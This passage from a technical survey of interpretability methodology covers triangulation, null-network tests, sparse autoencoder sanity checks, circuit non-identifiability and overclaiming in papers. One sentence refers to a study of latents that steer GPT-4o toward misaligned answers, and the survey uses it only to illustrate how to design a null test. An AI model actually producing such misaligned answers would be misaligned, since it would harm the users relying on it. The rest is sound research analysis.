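With the illustrative values $\gamma = 0.02$ and $m = 20$, the chance of at least one convincing result when no mechanism exists rises from 2% for a single attempt to 33% for 20 independent attempts. If a real mechanism looks convincing 90% of the time, a convincing result from a single attempt is 45 times as likely when the mechanism exists as when it doesn't. After 20 attempts, it is only about three times as likely, however polished the report is.

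Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring the false-positive rate directly by running the whole analysis, including the rule for choosing what to report, on a case where the target is absent. For Mechanist, researchers could ask for the mechanism behind a behaviour in a network with random weights, let the agents switch methods and revise as usual, and count how often they report a mechanism. The system saves its plans and results from each attempt, so researchers could also count the analyses it tried and dropped in the same test.

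## Whether agreement between successive methods counts as confirmation

In Mechanist's checking stage, a conclusion counts as more robust if other methods also support it. Human researchers often argue the same way. If a probe, a patching experiment and a steering experiment all point to one component, three methods seem to have confirmed the finding. How much the later results add depends on how often they would have agreed with the first one if it had been wrong.

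### Triangulation

Triangulation, or testing one claim with several methods, works only if the methods fail for different reasons. If a false candidate passes the first test because the prompts were odd, a second test on other prompts will probably reject it, but a second test on the same prompts may not.

Bayes' rule makes the condition exact. Let $T$ mean that a candidate is real, $F$ that it is false, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ that it passed the first and second tests. Then

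$$\frac{P(T \mid A_1, A_2)}{P(F \mid A_1, A_2)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(A_1 \mid T)}{P(A_1 \mid F)} \times \frac{P(A_2 \mid A_1, T)}{P(A_2 \mid A_1, F)}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the other two are likelihood ratios. The last one compares how often real and false candidates pass the second test *given that they passed the first*.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidates are real, so the prior odds are 1:99. Each test passes 90% of real candidates and 9% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. The first test keeps 90 real candidates and 891 false ones, so about 9% of the survivors are real. If the second test's errors are independent of the first's, it keeps 81 real candidates and 80 false ones, so about half of the survivors are real.

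Now suppose that the second test passes 90% of the real candidates that passed the first test and half of the false ones. It then keeps 81 real candidates and about 446 false ones, so the chance that a surviving candidate is real is only about 15%. The second test's likelihood ratio is now 1.8 instead of 10. About four stages with a ratio of 1.8 would add as much evidence as one independent test.

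### What successive stages share

The most obvious thing that stages share is prompts. In the earlier example of 1,000 components with no average effect, about eight of the ten that attribution patching selected also passed exact patching on the same prompt pairs. Even if components with a real effect always passed, passing the second test would multiply the odds that a component's effect is real by only 1/0.8 = 1.25.

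Successive methods often share an output measure too. For example, two methods that use the difference between two names' logits will agree that a component doesn't matter if it raises both logits equally. Many methods also rely on gradients. Attribution patching and a circuit search built on it will both overlook a saturated attention head, so their agreement is not evidence that the head is unimportant.

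The same researcher also usually applies each method. If they expect a certain result, they may look for a bug when the second method contradicts the first, but not when it agrees. This makes agreement more common whether or not the finding is true.

A later stage can still confirm one aspect of a finding while leaving another untested. For example, exact patching tests the straight-line approximation but not the prompts.

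### Finding a fact and editing it

In one early case, two methods for studying factual knowledge gave conflicting results. Researchers had used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact, then changed the fact by editing weights in the layers it identified. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm the location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that inference on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly.

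Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model can no longer answer correctly. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. For the edits, Hase and colleagues mainly used ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by the rise in that answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

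If successful edits confirm the location found by tracing, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Because edits work at almost every layer, a successful edit at one layer has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence that the layer stores the fact.

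Scores this close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues tested three other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance in edit success. Much of the variance remained unexplained, yet tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results were most clearly related to edit success on an artificial task that used the same noised input as tracing.

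Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing identifies where the model carries information, while editing identifies where an intervention can override it. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. If their interpretation is right, a successful edit adds no evidence about where the fact is stored. Their experiments cover short English prompts and two older models, so the exact numbers may not hold for current systems.

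### A patch that works through an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed a mechanism that could produce this mismatch. They studied subspace patching, which replaces an activation only along a chosen direction $v$ of length one and leaves the rest alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^{\top}h_A - v^{\top}h_B)\,v$$

Here $h_B$ is the activation on the current input and $h_A$ the one on the other input.

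Their smallest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and adds the third value to twice the second, so the output is always $x$. The first value has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, and the third carries the input through.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from an input of 5, along the direction that combines the first two hidden values equally. The patch adds 2 to each of them, so the hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third value would give the same output, though the network never uses the first two values to carry the input to the output. The first value differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds part of that difference to the second value, which can change the output.

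Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used gradient descent to find a direction in layer 8 that represents which of the two names comes first. They did this once in the residual stream and once in the MLP, which the original circuit study had found to contribute little. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

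| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the disconnected part is the part that the layer's output weights cancel. In the residual stream, it is the part that the three name mover heads don't use to compute where to attend. Removing the disconnected part makes little difference in the residual stream but eliminates most of the effect in the MLP. Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly improves the model's performance.

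The direction search and the patch agree because the search trains the direction to make the patch succeed, so their agreement is not a second piece of evidence. Testing on new data doesn't make them independent. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on sentences with different names, objects, places and templates from those used in training, and they also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

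They connected this to editing by showing that a ROME edit is often approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit scores fell below 0.001. An edit to a layer that doesn't store the fact may therefore succeed by using a normally inactive path.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the direction search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about how networks represent information. They applied the decomposition to the third hidden value in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine carrier. Removing its disconnected part leaves only a fifth of the effect, so patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. A sound direction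 can therefore fail the test.

Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the partial shift matters because several components often contribute to one signal, and three like this one would together reliably change the answer.

The reply weakens the decomposition test, but it doesn't explain the contrast with patching the whole MLP. That contrast is a useful check because nobody trained the whole-activation patch to succeed. It isn't conclusive, since two real signals in the MLP could cancel each other, though Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely in so many layers. Wu and colleagues' own search gave similar results, with an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups mostly agree about where GPT-2 small stores this information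 but disagree about how to describe the MLP result.

### A high label score without the label

Chains that study latents often end with an automatic score for each latent's label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measured how well a rule that ignores the label could do on these scoring tasks.

The main data come from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores latents with their labels and scores. In a test called fuzzing, a language model reads the label and a short text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The software marks tokens differently in texts where the latent is active and texts where it isn't. In 1,001 stored runs on GPT-2 small, texts had an average of 1.9 marks when the latent was active and 3.6 when it wasn't.

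A rule that only counts marks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on active and inactive texts) of 0.969, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. This rule has an advantage because it is built with advance knowledge of how many marks each inactive text receives. Chen finalized a second rule, which doesn't use that information, before testing it on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On a small set of 27 runs from a Gemma model, the comparison was inconclusive.

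Chen didn't find that the language models exploit the marks. Neither of the two models tested followed the count, and the one rescored without the cue was about as accurate as before. A separate preregistered test didn't show that another cue, the position of the strongest activation, changes which latents rank highest. The labels may therefore be as good as the scores suggest, but a high score alone doesn't show that they are.

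Chen recommends reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the label alongside the usual score, and repeating the test with shuffled labels. In one such test, a model predicted each latent's activations from its label, on text cut at random points to remove the position cue. Its predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 with the original labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels. This difference is much better evidence that the labels contain information about the latents.

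### Running the whole chain on a null network

To judge agreement between stages, a researcher needs to know how often false candidates pass all of them. The researcher can estimate this by running the whole chain, unchanged, on a null network, which is known to lack the mechanism. This method doesn't assume that the stages are independent. In the worked example, 4.5% of false candidates and 81% of real ones pass both dependent tests, so the combined likelihood ratio is 18, the same as 10 × 1.8.

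The best-known demonstration of this idea is a 2009 study described in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels in the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted what the photographs showed. The researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

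*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment on BERT, a 2018 Google language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The input was 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Several directions in the random network's activations correlated with the label at $p < 0.05$, and a probe predicted the label better than chance, even in cross-validation. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations but not the probe's success, because a random network can preserve some information about sentiment.

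The paper therefore compares the trained network with many random ones. If $B$ null networks give scores $S_1, \dots, S_B$ and the real network gives $S$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : S_b \ge S\}}{B + 1}$$

A test with 20 null networks can reach $p = 0.048$, and one with 100 can reach $p = 0.0099$. In a test with 100 random versions of BERT and 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the trained network's middle layers beat the probes on the random networks.

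Even if none of 100 runs on null networks passes the chain, the false-positive rate could still be about 3%. A chain that detects real mechanisms 81% of the time would then have a likelihood ratio of at least 27, which is strong evidence but not enough to make a very unlikely hypothesis probable.

The same paper distinguishes four ways an interpretability result can fail. The first is estimation error, where the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests run without correction. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits poorly. The third is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when someone reports that a probe can read sentiment from a layer and concludes that the network computes it there.

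The random BERT case involves both estimation error and this kind of mismatch, and null networks are good for detecting both. They don't help much with non-identifiability, because two incompatible explanations can both fit the trained network and fail on a random one.

### Autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions. One had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, another did the same but kept the trained word embeddings, and a third used the model's weights from before training. They then generated labels for 100 latents sampled from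 each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

In many settings, latents from the random and trained networks had similar label scores and reconstruction measures. The similarity was greatest in the larger models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had no consistent representation. Label scores then fell to near chance.

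The noise control also helps with the question Chen's study raises. If language models got their fuzzing scores mainly by counting marks, they should have scored well on the noise control too, provided its test items carried the same cue. Their low scores on the noise control suggest that the labels for the random networks described something real about when the latents were active.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low, and latents usually responded to only one token or a few. So a label such as "the word 'river'" can be accurate for a latent even in a network that has learned nothing.

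Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite one on single-layer transformers, where label scores separated the two well, and another on chess games, where autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained models. Their own small models also showed a larger gap than their big ones. Whether a score passes the null test therefore depends on the model and data, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

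Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with restricted versions, whose encoder or decoder directions were fixed at random values or could move only a limited distance from them. The restricted and ordinary versions scored 0.87 and 0.90 respectively on label quality, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on a test of editing facts. These three standard measures and a fourth, reconstruction, can therefore agree that a dictionary is good even when training has had limited freedom to choose its directions.

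The closest match came from the version whose directions could move during training, so they were not fully random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could change each direction a great deal. When the decoder directions were fully fixed, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62, and the autoencoders reconstructed activations much less well. The probing score was less affected, reaching 0.70 in one setting, the same as the ordinary autoencoder. The case against using a probing score as confirmation is therefore stronger than the case against the editing test.

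### What different nulls can reject

Each null removes some possible explanations of a high score and leaves others in place.

| Null | What it keeps | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the text | Architecture and text alone produce the score |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | Also the learned word vectors | The word vectors alone produce the score |
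| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Early learning is enough to produce the score |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network | The search would match arbitrary labels equally well |
| Random circuits of equal size | The trained network and the task | Any circuit of that size would do as well |

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests whether Pythia-160M represents the location of places, using a linear probe that predicts latitude and longitude from place names. The trained word embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers lowers this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raises it slightly. If the baseline were guessing, the whole 45% would look like a discovery about the network's layers, but with random layers as the baseline, only the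 smaller difference between trained and random layers counts. That difference is statistically clear by the final layers.

A partly trained checkpoint is a more demanding null because the network has already learned a good deal about language. If a chain finds a circuit for the indirect object task both in the finished model and in a checkpoint that can't yet do the task, the circuit probably doesn't explain the behaviour. But the mechanism may start to form before the behaviour appears, so finding a circuit in the checkpoint isn't always a false positive.

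Comparing a circuit with random ones tests a narrower claim, that its components are special within the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the hypothesis tests that Shi and colleagues developed for circuits in 2024 as the closest existing version of what it recommends. In this kind of comparison, a researcher draws many random circuits the same size as the proposed one and counts how many match its faithfulness. A circuit that keeps 87% of the logit difference is much less impressive if half the random circuits do too.

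Selection can make this comparison too easy to pass. Suppose a search tries 1,000 circuits that are no better than random and reports the most faithful one. If the researcher compares that circuit with 100 new random circuits on the same prompts, it will beat all of them about 91% of the time (1,000/1,100), giving a p-value of about 0.01. The comparison needs new prompts, or a null that repeats the search and keeps the best circuit each time.

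Some stages can't run meaningfully on a random network. In OpenAI's persona study, a random model would produce no false positives simply because it would write gibberish, which no latent could turn into misaligned answers. A better null would start with a model fine-tuned on harmless answers. Researchers could put the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most in that model through the same steering and tuning stages. If as many of them steered GPT-4o toward misalignment as in the original study, the first filter would have contributed little.

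### The structure in random networks

One objection to random nulls is that random networks aren't empty. Language has structure before any network processes it, since each sentence uses only a few of the many words and topics it could. Heap and colleagues model such data as $x = Dz$ plus a little noise, where $z$ is a long list of mostly zero entries and $D$ maps them to a shorter vector. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

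$$Wx = (WD)z + \text{noise}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. An autoencoder that recovers these entries from the random network's activations is working correctly. In experiments with small networks, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make data look sparser than it was, but they leave open which effect explains their main results.

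This objection is right about what the autoencoder finds, and it limits what a null comparison can show. A similar score on a random network shows that the score doesn't depend on anything the trained network learned. The score therefore can't support a claim that training produced the latents, though the latents aren't necessarily false.

A trained network may also use structure that it would have had without training. The words "terrible" and "wonderful" have different vectors even in a random BERT, which could be why probes can predict sentiment from it, and a trained BERT might rely on the same difference. A probe's failure to beat the random networks doesn't show whether it does. A researcher could remove the probe's direction from the trained model's activations and see whether this harms its judgements of film reviews more than removing a random direction does. That test could still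 give the wrong answer, for example if another part of the network takes over, but not for the same reason as the probe.

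## Why several explanations can pass the same tests

Even a chain of methods that never reports a mechanism in a null network can fail to single out one explanation, because several explanations of a trained network may pass the same tests equally well. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests. Méloux and colleagues borrowed the term from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data can determine its value.

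### More data or different data

Suppose a machine multiplies its input first by $a$ and then by $b$, and a researcher sees only the input $x$ and a noisy output:

$$y = abx + \varepsilon$$

If every input is 1, the average of $n$ outputs estimates $ab$ with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. More data can make this estimate as precise as the researcher likes. But if the product is 6, then $a = 2, b = 3$ and $a = 1, b = 6$ fit equally well with any amount of data. To tell them apart, the researcher needs a different kind of measurement, such as the value between the two steps.

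A chained pipeline usually ends with one circuit and one description of it. That circuit may have scored clearly higher than the alternatives, scored highest by luck on the prompts used, or tied with thousands of others. Later stages use only the selected circuit, so the final result looks the same in all three cases.

Rerunning the chain on new prompts helps only partly. If the circuits differ from run to run, the cause could be noise, ties or both. If they agree, the software may just be breaking ties the same way each time.

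Sheng and Fu (2026) found a clear case of this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit and measured the overlap between the lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.666, about the same as for two lists of ten that share eight heads.

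But many heads had equal scores, so the scores did not determine which heads belonged in the top ten. The software broke the ties by the heads' position in the network's numbering. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.028, which means the lists shared less than one head on average.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check the possible explanations one by one and find out how many pass. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many algorithms compute XOR. One is "A or B, but not both", which computes "A or B" and "A and B" as intermediate steps. Another is "A without B, or B without A", which uses neither of those steps.

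In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for every consistent way to read the neurons in those subnetworks as logic gates. In the algorithm-first search, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched each one's intermediate steps in every interchange test.

| Order of work | What they counted | Perfect answers |
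|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Circuits | 85 |
| Circuit first | Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Algorithm first | Algorithms that fit, out of two tried | 2 |
| Algorithm first | Mappings from algorithm to neurons | 159 |

The circuit-first search alone gives 45,543 explanations. A chain that picked one circuit and then described it would return one of these, with a perfect score at both stages. More data would hardly help narrow these down, because XOR has only four inputs apart from any added noise.

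A single circuit can have many interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when inputs A and B are both 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if the dividing line is at 0.3, and "A and B" if it is at 0.7.

The totals include explanations that many researchers would consider closely related. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, even if they agree on everything else. But the two algorithms that passed compute different intermediate results, so some of the explanations differ in more than location.

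They then trained many more networks on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for circuit first and from 8 to 3,700 for algorithm first. The circuit-first totals are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that used more than 70% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

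Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 that worked. Each of these, joined to all the earlier layers, makes a working circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least that many.

Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments either. It would also be odd to reject a completely different account of a network because its circuit has one more neuron.

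### Two circuits with 96 connections in common

Researchers can look for a second circuit for the same task, even though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for the indirect object task in GPT-2. They searched for a small set of connections that performs the task on its own, with all other connections set to zero, and then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

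The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Both ranked the right name higher on every test prompt. As Chen and colleagues extended the search to 20 sets, fewer and fewer connections were common to all of them. They also found a set of three connections that performs the task, and they could still find good alternatives after removing any one of the three.

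This is strong evidence that the test doesn't identify a unique circuit. It is weaker evidence for Chen and colleagues' interpretation that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When they removed the first set from the full network, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though more than 90% of the second set remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second set stops working when the rest of the network is running. In the second case, the search found a way to do the task with GPT-2's parts that GPT-2 itself may not use.

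The test is also lenient, since a circuit passes if it ranks one name above another. Fewer circuits would pass a stricter test that compared all the output probabilities with the full model's.

### How much circuits change between runs

Most studies don't search for a second circuit, so the problem usually shows up when someone repeats the analysis and gets a different result. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced such changes through each step of circuit discovery. They first computed the exact effects of patching in GPT-2 small, one connection and one prompt pair at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, so a connection can matter much more on some prompts than on others. With attribution patching, a faster approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation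 adds a good deal of noise.

Averaging over prompts reduces this variation, but a cut-off can magnify what is left. Suppose a connection's true average effect is 3% above the cut-off and the effect's standard deviation across prompts is half its mean. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean, and the estimated average falls below the cut-off in about 28% of data sets. If the standard deviation equals the mean, this rises to about 39%. With 10,000 prompts and the smaller standard deviation, it almost never happens. More prompts don't remove the approximation's systematic error, so the average still settles on the wrong value.

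To measure the effect on whole circuits, they used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The three tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year. For each combination of model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap data sets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and reran the whole discovery process on each. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new data sets of the same kind. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is again the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree.

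| Change to the prompts | Overlap between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New data sets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections when their overlap is 0.561, and 88% when it is 0.790. The paraphrasing row leaves out the verb task, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows. Overlap was generally lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

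Changing the method made a bigger difference than changing the prompts. On the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one setting gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10, with only three connections in common. The settings differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in which replacement activations they used. The two circuits had almost the same error, 19% and 20%, so error gives no reason to choose between them.

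Other results are weaker evidence about identifiability. On the indirect object task, two settings gave circuits of six and nine connections, with only one in common. But both circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they don't show that different explanations can pass the same test. The same is true of much of the bootstrap result, where the average error was 44%.

Méloux and colleagues describe instability as consistent with non-identifiability but not proof of it, since some of the instability may come from noise and approximation error that better methods could reduce. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap data sets, and a typical circuit in their study does not meet that standard.

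### Different connections, same computation

Two circuits can have few connections in common and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a copying task. The model reads five random words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and should produce the target. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare, so the team divided the vocabulary into four frequency bands and added a control condition with a natural mixture. They ran automated circuit discovery three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

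At first the circuits looked specialised. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), only about 27% of a circuit's connections also appeared in the other four conditions. A researcher who compared diagrams might conclude that the model uses a different mechanism to copy rare words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the circuits on each other's prompts. They started from the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. The additions improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, keeping the connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by keeping only those found in all five. The circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in function,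 which the researchers call phantom specialisation.

Repeated runs on the same band show that the exact connections can matter little. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs. But across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another run's test prompts averaged 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own run's test prompts.

These transfer tests would prove little if they couldn't detect real specialisation. To check that they could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer either by copying a word from the prompt or by looking one up in a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, removing groups of components confirmed that the two methods relied on different parts. Circuits for the same method had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different methods. Connections specific to one method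 gave no benefit on the other.

The overlap figures from the bootstrap study may therefore exaggerate how far the underlying explanations differ. The algorithm "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed" can stay the same even when three quarters of the connections change. But the copying task was chosen to have one mechanism, so it can't show how often circuits for other tasks agree. When Rai and colleagues swapped circuits between variants of the same task, the swap worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs.

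Circuits also transferred unevenly. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, while circuits found with more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and the difference mostly reversed in a second task about verb agreement. They leave open whether the model contains several complete pathways or one mechanism with many interchangeable connections.

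### How a circuit is scored

A lenient test lets more circuits pass, and researchers test circuits in different ways. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network, and that a circuit with a good average score can still fail on individual inputs.

The copying study adds another such choice. A researcher can keep only the circuit's connections, or keep every outgoing connection from any component with at least one connection in the circuit. Most circuit studies use something like the second rule. Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both rules to the connections shared by all five conditions. The second rule raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. A paper could thus report an incomplete circuit as nearly perfect because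 the test had restored the missing connections.

Coarser descriptions have a similar problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were consistent from one example to the next, but most of them contained largely the same MLP blocks, and removing one task's circuit harmed performance on an unrelated task about as much as on its own. The neuron circuits were specific to a task but changed from example to example. Coarser descriptions can therefore agree simply because there are fewer ways for them to differ.

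For the same reason, overlap between circuits should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. When Sheng and Fu repeatedly extracted a circuit from the same model, the top ten groups of connections had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80. In the model with 75% of its weights set to zero, random selections of the same size had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77.

Some of their other claims held up better. They ranked three training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention heads differently. In the sparse model, they also removed the components that appeared in circuits for multi-rule proofs but not in those for the single rules involved. Accuracy on the multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5%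 or higher. This shows that these components help the model combine rules, even if other sets of components would too.

### Whether an explanation needs to be unique

Some researchers think we shouldn't require explanations to be unique. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control a model, and several can be good at once. Méloux and colleagues point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They also interpret the dispute about subspace patching in these terms. Makelov and colleagues wanted to know which path the network normally uses, and Wu and colleagues replied in part that their method still predicts and changes behaviour.

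*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this view that Nanda and others put forward in 2025. In that version, researchers choose measurable tasks where success would bring a larger goal closer, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. *Position* replies that success on the chosen task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real goal. It cites probes built on sparse autoencoders that stopped working when the data changed.

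This reply seems right where explanations make different predictions outside the tests. For example, "find the repeated name and output the other one" and "find the latest name and output the other one" give the same answer on the standard indirect object sentences, so a researcher who cares only about those sentences can use either. The two explanations give different answers when the latest name is not the repeated one. Anyone who wants to predict the model's answers in those cases has to know which explanation is correct, and can find out by testing the model on them.

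If two explanations agree on every input and every intervention anyone could try, the pragmatist has the better case, because no use of the model would depend on which one we chose. The physics example meets this condition, but most rival circuits don't, because researchers have compared them on only a few kinds of prompt.

How much of an explanation needs to be unique also depends on what it is used for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of directions, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual directions within the group.

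### Papers that claim more than they tested

Non-uniqueness is most harmful when a paper presents its explanation as the only possible one. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to measure how often the wording goes beyond the evidence. They rated both the method and the wording on three levels. The first is association, such as a probe's accuracy, and the second is the effect of an intervention, such as patching. The third covers what would have happened in a particular case, as well as claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique.

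Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had wording at a higher level than the method, with a confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. Most of these were one level too high. Typically, a paper patches some components, finds that this changes the behaviour, and calls them "the circuit". The experiment shows that intervening on the components is enough to change the output, but it doesn't rule out other ways the model could produce the behaviour. In the 16 papers on circuit discovery, the average share of claims worded at too high a level was 64%. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the pattern.

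The audit has weaknesses, most of which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original ratings, and when seven language models rated the same claims, their agreement on the size of the gap was only moderate (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The papers were not a formal sample. The audit treated a cautious phrase such as "may encode" the same as "encodes". Its scale is also strict about necessity. If removing a component makes a behaviour fail, a paper that calls the component necessary still counts as overclaiming unless it has ruled out alternatives.

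"The circuit" can also simply mean the circuit that the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims whose only fault was such conventional wording, the share fell to 47%. The figure measures how a reader could interpret a paper, and the findings themselves may be sound. For the indirect object task, a safer wording would be that 26 heads keep 87% of the logit difference when averages replace the outputs of the other heads. This remains true however many other circuits can do the same.

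## Multiverse analysis: running every defensible version of the pipeline

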